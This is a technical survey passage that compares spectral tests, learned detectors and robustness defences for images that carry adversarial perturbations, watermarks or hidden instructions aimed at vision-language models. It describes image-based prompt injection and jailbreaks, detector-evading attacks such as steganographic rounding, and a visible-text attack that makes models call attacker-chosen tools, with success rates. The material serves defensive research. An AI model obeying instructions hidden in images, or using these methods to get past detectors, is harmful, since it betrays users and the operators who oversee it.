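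Fabrics, fences and window blinds can have patterns of any period, but photographing the scene again from another position will usually change the period in the image. In a single image, a cloth's pattern bends with its folds and a fence's spacing shrinks with distance, whereas a grid added to the file does not follow the objects in the picture. A patterned flat wall photographed straight on lacks these clues, and the only sign that the pattern belongs to the scene may be that it stops at the wall's edges.

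### Upsampling in image generators

Many image generators begin with a small array and enlarge it in stages, often doubling its width and height each time. One common method, transposed convolution, in effect inserts zeros between the existing values and uses a learned filter to fill the gaps. Inserting zeros copies the small array's spectrum to higher frequencies. If the filter doesn't remove these copies completely, a trace with a period of 2 pixels remains. Each later doubling also doubles the period, so after three more it is 16 pixels. The other common method enlarges the array by ordinary upsampling, then applies a learned filter. *Image Generation Models (2026)* reports research by Durall and colleagues showing that both methods can distort the spectrum.

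In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) describe peaks with periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels in images from several generators. To test how well these peaks alone distinguish generated images from real ones, they built a detector without a neural network. It filters out an image's coarse content, computes the spectrum's magnitudes and averages them on a fixed grid. They set the threshold to flag 5 per cent of a collection of real images, then tested 1,000 images from each generator.

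| Generator | Flagged with 8-pixel grid | Flagged with 16-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Leonardo AI | 100% | 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 99.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Flux.1 | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.4% | 97.4% |
| SDXL | 53.6% | 33.4% |
| Starry AI | 30.4% | 23.3% |

The average for the 8-pixel grid is about 76 per cent, although Mandelli and colleagues report the figure as 86. They used only uncompressed images because JPEG's blocks can hide the generator's peaks. They also left out SynthBuster, an earlier detector based on such peaks, because it flagged too many real photographs.

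The results for Flux 1.1 Pro and Midjourney show that *S^2F-Net (2026)* is too general in claiming that newer generators have effectively suppressed these structured traces. Still, the low rates for SDXL and Starry AI show that a clean spectrum doesn't rule out a generated image. Newer versions of any of these generators may behave differently.

Real photographs can also acquire these peaks, so the peaks don't show that a generator invented the picture. Mandelli and colleagues passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of three generators, which added peaks but left the visible content almost unchanged. Editing one object with a generator can have the same effect on the rest of the photograph. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts (2026)* reports a grid-like pattern at high frequencies in such edited images. Restoring the original pixels outside the edited object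 reduced the difference from the spectra of real images by a factor of up to 12.

Compression weakens some generator traces without removing them. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection (2026)*, real photographs that had passed through a generator's decoder had unusually high energy at the highest frequencies, and the increase was still visible after JPEG compression at quality 60. Because the increase is broad, its survival doesn't mean that isolated peaks would also survive.

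As with the reverse-SynthID carriers, the best control for a suspected watermark is a set of unmarked pictures from the same generator.

### The cost of the remedies

Using blocks that don't overlap doesn't increase the number of tests. Four blocks of 256×256 pixels have as many distinct bins in total as one 512×512 image, so the threshold stays at 16.4. However, this approach is less sensitive to a grid that covers the whole image, since each block contains only part of the grid.

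Searching over scale and angle takes more tests, which raises the detection threshold. *A possible solution to the difficult problem of geometrical distortion* points out that the permitted false-positive rate limits how many combinations a watermark detector can try. Suppose someone knows a pattern's original frequency but not how the image has been resized or rotated. Covering scales from half to double size and angles over 90 degrees, in steps that move the outermost peaks by about one bin, takes roughly 142,000 tests. For a single wave, this raises the threshold from 4.6 to 16.5 times the mean power, about the same as in a blind search, so knowing the original frequency no longer helps.

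A lattice with many peaks keeps more of its advantage, because random fluctuations rarely raise all the peaks at once. For 30 lattice points, the threshold for their total power rises from about 44 to 68 times the mean. The earlier grid, which brightened one pixel per 8×8 tile by a single grey level, gives a total of about 107 times the mean. Its margin over the threshold shrinks if the peaks fall between bins.

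Comparing suspect images with clean ones needs no extra tests, but both sets must have the same processing history. In *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection (2025)*, a detector trained on JPEG-compressed real photographs and generator reconstructions learned to recognise compression instead of generation. Similarly, a threshold based on mismatched clean images can detect differences in processing instead of a perturbation or watermark.

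The table is for a 512×512 image at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Thresholds are multiples of the mean noise power and assume white noise. The thresholds for overlapping blocks are slightly too strict because the blocks share pixels.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Number of tests | Threshold | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one transform of the whole image) | – | 131,072 | 16.4 | Misses the example ripple below about 8% coverage |
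| Separate 128-pixel blocks | Smearing, partial coverage | 131,072 | 16.4 | Peak of a full-image ripple falls from 2,600 to about 160 |
| Half-overlapping 128-pixel blocks | Partial coverage at an unknown position | About 401,000 | 17.5 | About three times as many tests |
| Whole image plus half-overlapping blocks of 256 and 128 pixels | Unknown distortion or coverage | About 827,000 | 18.2 | About six times as many tests |
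| Known wave, 20 possible output sizes | Folding after resizing | 20 instead of 1 | 7.6 instead of 4.6 | Requires the original frequency and a list of sizes |
| Known wave, search over scale and angle | Resizing and rotation | About 142,000 instead of 1 | 16.5 instead of 4.6 | No better than a blind search |
| Known 30-point lattice, search over scale and angle | Resizing and rotation | About 142,000 instead of 1 | Total of 68 instead of 44 | Requires energy at many lattice points |
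| Clean images from the same source | Harmless peaks | No extra tests | Measured on the clean images, and higher where they have peaks | Can hide a signal at the same frequencies; confirming a 1% rate takes about 300 images without a false alarm |

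## How learned detectors compare with spectral tests

A spectral test measures something its designer chose in advance, such as the height of a peak. A learned detector is a classifier trained on examples of manipulated and clean images, so it can use differences that nobody has described. Several related methods take measurements from an existing model instead of training a classifier. Learned detectors and these related methods can all respond to perturbations that contain no grid. The spectral and learned approaches overlap in SpectralDefense, which learns its weights for the Fourier magnitudes from attacked images.

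### A small network on the classifier's inner layers

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a middle layer of an image classifier. They trained the classifier as usual, froze its weights and made an attacked copy of every training image. They then trained the detector to distinguish the layer's outputs for clean images from those for attacked ones.

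On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector was more than 80 per cent accurate for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30 per cent, and more than 90 per cent accurate for attacks that cut it below 10 per cent. A detector with accuracy just above 90 per cent could still have flagged almost 20 per cent of the clean images as attacked.

A detector's ability to detect other attacks depended on the attack used to train it. On images from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM was 89 per cent accurate on FGSM but only 61 per cent on one version of DeepFool. A detector trained on another version of DeepFool was at least 81 per cent accurate on all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, so the best training attack for one data set may be a bad choice for another.

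Training a detector can also fail when the images contain a detectable signal. One detector trained on a weak iterative attack did no better than chance at detecting it, but another trained on a stronger version of the same attack detected the weak one with 78 per cent accuracy.

Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and uses both its gradient and the classifier's. Some settings of this attack reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance while keeping the classifier's below 30 per cent. After they retrained the detector on these attacks, its accuracy was above 70 per cent at every setting they tried.

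### Steganalysis networks

Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages in images. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), the latest steganalysis detectors are deep networks that learn from pairs of ordinary and message-carrying images. They need a different design from object recognition networks because the picture's content is noise for this task. Object recognition networks usually reduce the resolution early, which weakens the hidden signal relative to the picture. For example, averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the strength of independent noise but leaves smooth areas almost unchanged. Steganalysis networks therefore keep the full resolution in their early layers. A spectral test subtracts a denoised copy of the image to reduce the same interference from the picture's content.

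Adversarial perturbations, like hidden messages, are faint patterns added to an image, so steganalysis tools may detect them. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) reports that a detector using an improved set of steganalysis features accurately detected several attacks, including Carlini–Wagner. It argues that attackers can't directly target the detector because it isn't a neural network and so has no gradient to follow.

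That protection is limited, because an attacker can make a perturbation less detectable without the detector's gradient. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) borrows a technique from steganography that gives each pixel a score for how easily a change there could be detected. Changes in textured areas usually have lower scores. An attack's output has to be rounded to whole pixel values, and the method chooses the rounding with the lowest total score that still fools the classifier.

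One study used SRNet, a leading steganalysis network at the time, among its detectors, with 17,000 ImageNet photographs for training and 1,000 for testing. It concluded that steganography helps the attacker more than steganalysis helps the defender.

### Distances between embeddings

Vision-language models turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which represents its content. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, test whether an image's embedding lies unusually far from those of clean images. Two of their four scores are

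$$\text{k-NN}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r_j,\qquad \text{LID}=\left(-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

where r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest embeddings in a random batch of clean images, and r_max is the largest of them. The k-NN score is the average distance. LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The other two scores are the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average clean embedding relative to the usual variation in each direction, and an estimate of how densely clean embeddings fill the surrounding area.

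The method needs access to the model's embeddings and a set of clean images. The k-NN score uses attack examples only to choose its threshold, which an operator could instead choose from clean images alone. The LID version needs attack examples to train a classifier on scores from several layers.

For an attack of up to 8 grey levels on a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the k-NN score had an AUC of 99.7 per cent on ImageNet. At a threshold that caught 95 per cent of attacked images, it flagged 1.6 per cent of clean ones. Another model, ALBEF, has a further network that combines image and text, and an attack on that network's output was much harder to detect. The k-NN score's AUC fell to 52 per cent, and at the same detection rate it flagged 94 per cent of clean images. The Mahalanobis distance did better, with an AUC of 81 per cent, but still flagged 65 per cent of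 clean images.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If clean embeddings lie near a surface and an attacked one lies far enough from it, the theorem states that the attacked one is, on average, farther from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding is. This doesn't follow from that condition alone, because a point above the middle of the surface can be closer to most clean embeddings than a clean embedding at the edge is. Their measurements also include exceptions. For the same kind of attack on TCL, a model similar to ALBEF, the k-NN score had an AUC of 33 per cent on Flickr30k, so attacked images usually lay closer to their clean neighbours than clean images did.

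The detector is weaker when the attacker also minimises its score. In image-retrieval tests, the k-NN score's AUC on CLIP fell from almost 100 per cent to between 60 and 74 per cent. LID did better in most cases, but on one CLIP model its AUC fell from 99 to 32 per cent. These results don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' description of the method as robust to adaptive attacks.

### Attention during an irrelevant question

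Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *PIP*, ask the model a yes-or-no question unrelated to the user's request, such as "Is there a clock?" They ignore the answer and use the model's attention weights, which determine how much each visual token influences the first word of the answer. In their main test model, InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, the language model has 32 layers and receives 32 visual tokens, which gives 1,024 numbers per image. A support vector machine classifies the image from these numbers.

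The training set for PIP was 5,000 photographs from COCO and 5,000 attacked copies, which PGD had changed by at most 8 grey levels. On new COCO images with the same attack, PIP detected 96.5 per cent of attacked images and flagged about 1 per cent of clean ones. Without retraining, it detected 98 per cent of images attacked with the Carlini–Wagner method. Weaker perturbations were harder to detect, and PIP caught 83 per cent of images changed by at most 4 grey levels and 38 per cent of those changed by at most 2.

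Changing the photographs affected the detector more than changing the attack did. On ImageNet, the same detector flagged about 10 per cent of clean images. Zhang and colleagues also report a rate of 10 per cent on COCO, in a test with an attack on the image encoder. They attribute this to the unfamiliar attack, but the choice of attack can't affect how often a fixed detector flags clean images. All the figures for that test match the ImageNet figures, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

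Flagging an image only if all three questions raised an alarm lowered the ImageNet false-positive rate to about 6 per cent, but it also lowered the detection rate from 94 to 90 per cent. Each extra question requires another run of the model. The classifier also has to be retrained for every model, because models differ in their number of layers and attention patterns.

### Comparing what the model makes of an image

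*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's answer instead of its internal values. The model describes the image, a text-to-image generator draws a new picture from the description, and a separate encoder compares the embeddings of the original and the new picture. If an attack made the model describe a dog as a bus, the new picture shows a bus and the similarity is low.

MirrorCheck doesn't train a classifier, but Fares and colleagues need attacked images to set its threshold, which they choose to maximise the difference between the detection and false-positive rates. One version picks its generator and encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights, so that an attacker can't prepare for a particular combination. This version's accuracy was mostly around 90 per cent or higher for UniDiffuser, BLIP and BLIP-2, but only 73 to 85 per cent for LLaVA,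 depending on the number of encoders and the noise.

The method depends on the attack changing the description, so it has little to detect when a hidden instruction makes the model add an advertisement to an otherwise correct description, or when the hidden signal is a watermark that doesn't affect the answer.

A more recent detector compares an image with many short texts and with altered copies of itself. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, give CLIP-style models 70 general prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. For each image, the model produces one similarity score per prompt. The detector reduces these scores to 43 numbers, which describe

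- the average, spread and maximum in each category, and how evenly the scores are distributed among categories
- how much the scores differ between prompts with similar meanings
- how far the scores are from those of clean images
- how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast.

A small neural network classifies the image from these numbers. It must be trained on attacked images and needs access to the vision model's embeddings, but the vision model itself stays unchanged.

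The measurements from slightly altered copies of the image contributed most. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, a detector using only the category scores caught 74 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Adding these measurements raised this to 88 per cent, and the full set of measurements reached 93 per cent. ScaleGuard also compares several versions of an image, but it looks for text that appears only when the image shrinks.

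Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three models on three image collections. The table gives the average AUC, in per cent, over the nine combinations. The last column gives the results of a simple test that uses only the model's confidence in its top answer.

| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained only on PGD | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4 | 96.8 | 93.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 95.0 | 87.3 |
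| Carlini–Wagner | 98.1 | 94.5 | 78.1 |
| Flow | 99.6 | 92.8 | 85.3 |

MI-FGSM and much of AutoAttack resemble PGD, so the results for the other two attacks are better evidence of transfer. Flow is especially different from PGD because it bends the image slightly instead of adding noise. Training the detector on a different attack from the one it was tested on reduced performance most for Flow, by almost 7 percentage points. Even when the training and test attacks matched, the simple confidence test did better than the trained detector in 6 of the 45 comparisons, and all 6 were on Tiny-ImageNet.

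Vashagh and Razavi-Far also compared response profiles with the four GeoDetect scores under attacks that took each detector into account. On CIFAR-10, response profiles had an average AUC of 79 per cent, while the GeoDetect scores had 66 to 69 per cent. On STL-10, response profiles had 84 per cent and the GeoDetect scores 65 to 75 per cent. Response profiles are therefore harder to evade, but an AUC near 80 per cent is too low for a detector that has to keep false alarms rare.

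### Fourier features and embeddings on the same images

*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a spectral score with learned detectors for finding images that carry hidden instructions. These images are used in two kinds of attack. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides the instruction, for example in the photograph on a CV that a recruiter asks a model to summarise. In a jailbreak, the user supplies the image to get around the model's safety training.

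The spectral score needs only the pixels. It is the average of two measurements. One divides the energy more than 8 bins from the centre of the spectrum by the energy closer in. The other is based on entropy, which measures how evenly the magnitudes are spread:

$$H_{\text{sur}}=\sum_{u,v}q(u,v)\log q(u,v)$$

where q(u, v) is each magnitude divided by the sum of all magnitudes. Neither measurement looks for peaks or a lattice.

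The embedding score needs access to the image encoder and a few malicious images. DE-FIVE makes 50 copies of the image, each with a random 99 per cent masked, and combines their embeddings. It then subtracts the embedding of the full image and compares the difference with the average difference for 32 known malicious images. DE-FIVE's score is a weighted sum of the spectral and embedding scores. The table gives the AUC for LLaVA-1.6, in per cent. VLMGuard is an earlier detector that trains a classifier on the embeddings of unlabelled images.

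| Method | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Energy ratio alone | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Entropy alone | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Full spectral score | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| MirrorCheck | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Embedding score, 32 examples | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Embedding score, 64 examples | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| VLMGuard | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| DE-FIVE (spectral and embedding, 32 examples) | 95.4 | 95.2 |

The spectral score did better than MirrorCheck on both kinds of attack but worse than the methods that use embeddings. Adding it to the embedding score improved results by 2 to 3 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of malicious examples did.

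These differences are uncertain. The prompt-injection test has only 25 clean images, so an AUC of 87 per cent has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and a single false alarm changes the false-positive rate by 4 points. Zhong and colleagues report only AUCs, and for each kind of attack they chose the weight that gave the best results on the test images. With the prompt-injection weight, DE-FIVE scored 93.0 per cent on jailbreaks, below VLMGuard, but with the jailbreak weight it beat VLMGuard on both kinds of attack.

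The explanation for the spectral score is also doubtful. Zhong and colleagues state that H_sur moves closer to zero as the spectrum becomes more spread out, but the formula gives the opposite. H_sur is −log N for N equal magnitudes and zero for a single nonzero magnitude. Fine noise therefore raises the energy ratio but lowers H_sur, and these changes push the average in opposite directions. H_sur also depends on image size. Doubling the width and height lowers it by about 1.4 if the spectrum keeps its shape, so a fair test needs clean and malicious images of the same dimensions. The score did separate the images in this experiment, but the reason remains unclear.

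The comparison also does not evaluate peak detection. A test for a grid of known spacing would probably have failed on these images, because there is no reason to expect them to contain one. The PIP and response-profile experiments include no spectral test.

### Choosing between the two approaches

The most important difference is the kind of signal each approach can find. Learned detectors are better for perturbations computed for a single image, which usually have no period, and for Flow's small distortions. Spectral tests are better for image-scaling attacks, which leave a strong grid in the original file. Once the file is shrunk, the model may receive an ordinary photograph that produces ordinary embeddings and attention and a correct description, so GeoDetect, PIP and response profiles would be unlikely to flag it. Watermarks pose a similar problem for detectors that depend on the model's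 behaviour, though a steganalysis network or a classifier trained on marked images could still find one.

A spectral test needs only clean images to set its threshold. If the peak positions are known, it can detect a new image-scaling attack, provided the attack targets the same resizer. A learned detector depends on its training examples, and may learn the quirks of one attack program, or of the photographs and file formats in its training set, as PIP's false alarms on ImageNet suggest. But a fixed spectral rule can also fail if the attacker changes the pattern, and it can't be retrained to find a signal with no peaks.

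Spectral tests also need much less computation. A Fourier transform of a 224×224 colour image takes roughly 12 million arithmetic operations, while one pass through a typical image encoder takes billions. On an Nvidia A100 processor, Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 29 milliseconds per image for response profiles, which need four encoder passes, and 6 milliseconds for the k-NN score. DE-FIVE needs 51 encoder passes, PIP needs an extra run of the whole model, and MirrorCheck needs a description and a newly generated picture. If the system already computes the embedding to answer the user, the k-NN score adds very little computation.

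When a spectral test raises an alarm, it also gives a frequency, which an analyst can compare with the scaling ratio, JPEG's block size or a known watermark. Most learned detectors return only a score, with some partial exceptions. MirrorCheck produces a description and a picture that a person can check against the original. For PIP, Zhang and colleagues also built a decision tree that uses only two attention values and is 88 per cent accurate, but those values don't show what in the image caused the alarm.

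After JPEG compression, spectral peak detection still finds most whole-image scaling attacks but misses many small triggers. The PIP, DE-FIVE and response-profile experiments didn't include compressed or resized copies. Steganalysis networks and the DE-FIVE spectral score depend on fine detail, so compression is likely to affect them. Embedding-based methods analyse the image after the model's own resizing. If a perturbation no longer changes the embedding, it may also have stopped working.

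An operator who needs to detect both kinds of signal can run a spectral test on the original file and a learned detector on the version the model receives, with a stricter threshold for each.

| | Spectral test at known positions | Blind spectral search | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal found | A grid with the expected spacing | Any strong enough repeating pattern | Patterns like those in the examples, with or without a grid |
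| Examples needed | Clean images | Clean images | Usually attacked images too: 32 for DE-FIVE, 5,000 for PIP |
| Access needed | The resizer's settings, for scaling attacks | The image file | The image file for steganalysis, the model's answers for MirrorCheck, internal values for most others |
| Cost per image | One Fourier transform | One or a few transforms per channel | From one encoder pass to generating a new picture |
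| Reason for an alarm | Spacing and a likely source | Spacing, but not its source | Usually only a score |
| JPEG compression | Weakens the signal and can add peaks at the same positions | Weakens the signal and adds other peaks | Unknown for PIP, DE-FIVE and response profiles |
| Resizing before the test | Moves peaks away from the expected positions | Can find moved peaks if they survive | Unknown for PIP, DE-FIVE and response profiles |
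| New attacks | Works if the spacing is the same | Works if the pattern repeats | Varies: average AUC of 93 to 97% for response profiles trained on PGD |
| Typical false alarms | JPEG blocks and textures at the same frequencies | Any harmless repeating pattern | Clean images unlike those in training |

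## How robustness defences compare with detection

A robustness defence changes the model or its preprocessing to keep the answer correct despite a perturbation, usually without flagging the image. Some defences work against any small perturbation, whether or not it forms a grid. Others remove only fine patterns, or only the weakness that image-scaling attacks exploit.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses attacked images as training examples. At each step, the program computes the most damaging perturbation it can find for the current model, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the model to answer correctly despite it:

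$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the perturbation, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and L is the model's error. The method does not guarantee robustness, because a better attack may find perturbations that the training did not cover.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack or a stronger known attack alters them. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

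| Images and maximum change | Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Standard training | 94.8 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | Best robust model | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels | ResNet-50, standard training | 76.5 | 0 |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels | ResNet-50, adversarial training (2020) | 64.0 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet, 4 grey levels | Best robust model | 78.6 | 59.7 |

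The CIFAR-10 record was about 66 per cent in 2021. The current best model still gives a wrong answer under attack on about 21 per cent of the images it otherwise gets right. The newest entries date from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy models lose when they are made robust, found none later among 98 robust CIFAR-10 models. The ranking covers only classifiers, so it doesn't show how robust a model that answers in text would be.

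The two ResNet-50 rows give the fairest comparison of robust and standard training because they use the same architecture. Robust training lowered ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The best robust model scores 78.6 per cent, slightly more than the standard ResNet-50, but it is a much larger network and would probably score higher still with standard training.

Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling harmless changes to images. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a standard CIFAR-10 model gets 74 per cent of images right in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models get 22 to 39 per cent. They point to the explanation that fog mainly alters low frequencies, which are the gradual changes in brightness across an image, and that a model trained to ignore fine perturbations depends more on these. On average over many kinds of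 corruption, however, adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is slower but comes with a proof. The program makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the most common answer has probability p_A and the next most common has probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no perturbation smaller than

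$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

can change the smoothed answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The certified radius R limits the perturbation's total size, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

For example, if σ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. In a 224×224 colour image, this allows a root-mean-square change of 0.76 grey levels. A ripple with an amplitude of 1 grey level in all three channels has a total size of 1.08, so it can't change the answer. If the image's own noise has a standard deviation of 5 grey levels, a blind search would still find this ripple easily, because its spectral peak would be about 500 times the mean noise power. A perturbation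 that changes every value by 8 levels has a total size of 12.2, more than ten times the radius, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The program has to estimate p_A from repeated runs. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is at most about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies it is 3.8σ, so a hundred times as much computation extends the radius by only half. More noise also extends the radius, but a σ of 0.5 is 127 grey levels, enough to obscure small text and lower accuracy on clean images. The certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change, so the answer may still be wrong.

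### Filtering the image

An input transformation alters the image before the model processes it, in the hope of damaging the perturbation more than the picture. Gaussian blur is the easiest to analyse. If the blur has a standard deviation of s pixels, a wave with a frequency of f cycles per pixel keeps this fraction of its amplitude:

$$H(f)=e^{-2\pi^2s^2f^2}$$

| Period of the wave (pixels) | Amplitude left, s = 1 | Amplitude left, s = 2 |
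|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | Less than 0.1% |
| 4 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 73% | 29% |
| 32 | 98% | 93% |
| 64 | More than 99% | 98% |

The stronger blur almost completely removes a grid with a period of 4 pixels but barely weakens a smooth perturbation with a period of 64 pixels. An attacker who expects a blur can therefore use a perturbation with a longer period.

The same table shows that blurring also damages text. Letter strokes 2 pixels wide with 2-pixel gaps also have a period of 4 pixels, so a blur that removes the grid makes those letters unreadable. No linear filter can separate the grid from the strokes, because they occupy the same frequencies.

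Blur and other image degradation also reduce accuracy on clean images. In Croce and colleagues' tables, a standard CIFAR-10 model falls from 94.8 to 73.5 per cent on a collection that includes blur, noise, weather effects and JPEG compression. The best model designed for such images falls from 96.6 only to 92.8 per cent, so suitable training can recover much of the loss.

Blurring can make a grid too weak to affect the model, yet a spectral search may still detect it. In a 512×512 image with noise of standard deviation 5, the stronger blur reduces the amplitude of a ripple with a period of 4 pixels from 1 grey level to 0.007. It weakens the noise at that frequency equally, so the ripple becomes harder to detect mainly because of the small error from rounding pixels to whole numbers. The ripple's spectral peak falls from 2,600 to about 40 times the background power, which is still above the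 detection threshold of 16.4.

JPEG compression is less predictable than blur. It rounds weak coefficients to zero, so it tends to remove a faint fine pattern from a smooth sky but may keep part of it in textured areas. Random resizing leaves most slow waves intact but shifts the perturbation relative to the patches the model divides the image into.

Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The model replaces fine detail with detail typical of its training images, which can remove a perturbation but can also change a digit in small text. A repeating pattern can remain detectable even after strong noise is added. If the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels to the 512×512 image, a ripple with an amplitude of 1 grey level still produces a peak in the power spectrum at 26 times the mean noise power. Whether the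 ripple survives the noise removal depends on the diffusion model.

Any of these filters can also weaken a watermark that someone wants to read. In a 512×512 image, the random ±1 pattern from the keyed watermark example scores about 100 standard deviations above zero, but only about 27 after the stronger blur and rounding. In a 64×64 crop, the score falls from 13 to about 3, below the threshold of 4.8, unless the detector compensates for the blur. A system that checks for watermarks should do so before filtering the image.

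### Resizing that uses every pixel

Image-scaling attacks depend on software that ignores most pixels when it shrinks an image. Area scaling removes this cause by using every pixel. When an image shrinks from 896 to 224 pixels on each side, area scaling averages each block of 4×4 pixels, so changing one of the 16 pixels by 160 grey levels changes the output pixel by 10 levels. Nearest-neighbour scaling would change it by 160 if it used the altered pixel. To change the output by 160 levels under area scaling, the attacker has to change the block's average by 160, which people can see in the full-size image.

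Area scaling adds almost no computation and doesn't require a threshold, but it protects against only a narrow range of attacks. An attacker can give all 16 pixels in a block the same small change, which area scaling passes on at full strength, so it doesn't stop adversarial perturbations designed for the resizer. It also did almost nothing against the generated scenes of Zhao and colleagues, whose hidden words consist of gradual changes in brightness. A model trained with another resizer may lose some accuracy, so an operator should measure this before switching.

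### Measured effects on hidden perturbations

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, tested five defences against faint image noise that makes a model carry out a task other than the one the user typed. For example, when the user asks whether any cutlery is visible, the model answers as if asked which animal the picture shows. They computed the noise using one model, MiniGPT4-llama2, and tested it on that model and four others. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent, averaged over the five models.

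| Defence | COCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 90 | 74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| Random rotation by up to 15 degrees | 17 | 29 | 24 |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| SmoothVLM | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| DPS | 29 | 39 | 25 |

JPEG compression worked better than resizing or rotation, which suggests that part of the attack depends on fine detail, even though its objective penalises high frequencies to make the noise harder to see. JPEG was less effective in some other tests. When Yang and colleagues computed the noise on InstructBLIP and attacked the same model with TextVQA images, which contain text, the attack still succeeded 33 per cent of the time after compression.

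SmoothVLM makes five copies of the image, sets a random 20 per cent of the pixels in each to zero and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. For a mid-grey pixel, this masking amounts to noise with a standard deviation of 51 grey levels. The method therefore resembles randomised smoothing, but its noise isn't Gaussian and five copies are too few for a useful certificate. It also requires five runs of the model.

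DPS queries the model about three cropped versions of an image and uses the answers to guide the model's response to the full image. With DPS, attack success rates ranged from zero on BLIP-2 with COCO images to 72 per cent on MiniGPT4-llama2 with ImageNet images. In one test with noise from InstructBLIP, DPS raised the attack success rate on another model from 6 to 16 per cent.

These results probably overstate how well the defences would work, because the images weren't tailored to defeat each defence. They also don't include accuracy on ordinary questions, so it's unclear how much masking a fifth of the pixels would reduce it. All five models are fairly old, and on the newer Qwen2.5-VL the same noise succeeded only 8 to 26 per cent of the time without any defence.

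### Measured effects on visible instructions

A visible instruction is a different problem, because the model reads it as text and the attack needs no hidden noise. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, September 2026) tested a line of text at the top of a document image that tells the model to begin its answer with a string the attacker chose. The user asks an ordinary question about the document, and the attack succeeds only if the model calls the tool the attacker chose with exactly the right arguments. The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 tasks. OCR (optical character recognition) means that another model first transcribes the text in the image.

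| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Prompt to treat image text as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Prompt to call tools only at the user's request | 46 | 8 | 18 |
| Low-quality JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution and restoring the size | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| OCR with suspected instructions removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
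| Full OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

Filtering works poorly against an instruction written as text in a document image, because the instruction occupies the same frequencies as the document's own text. A filter strong enough to make the instruction unreadable also erases legitimate words of the same size. Searching for spectral peaks wouldn't help either, because adding a line of text to a page doesn't add a periodic grid.

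Removing suspected instructions from the OCR text was less effective than keeping all the text and marking it as untrusted. One likely reason is that the model still received the original image, which contained the removed text.

No defence reduced the attack's success rate to near zero on all three models. Chen and colleagues optimised the instructions against the undefended models, so an attacker who knew the defence might succeed more often.

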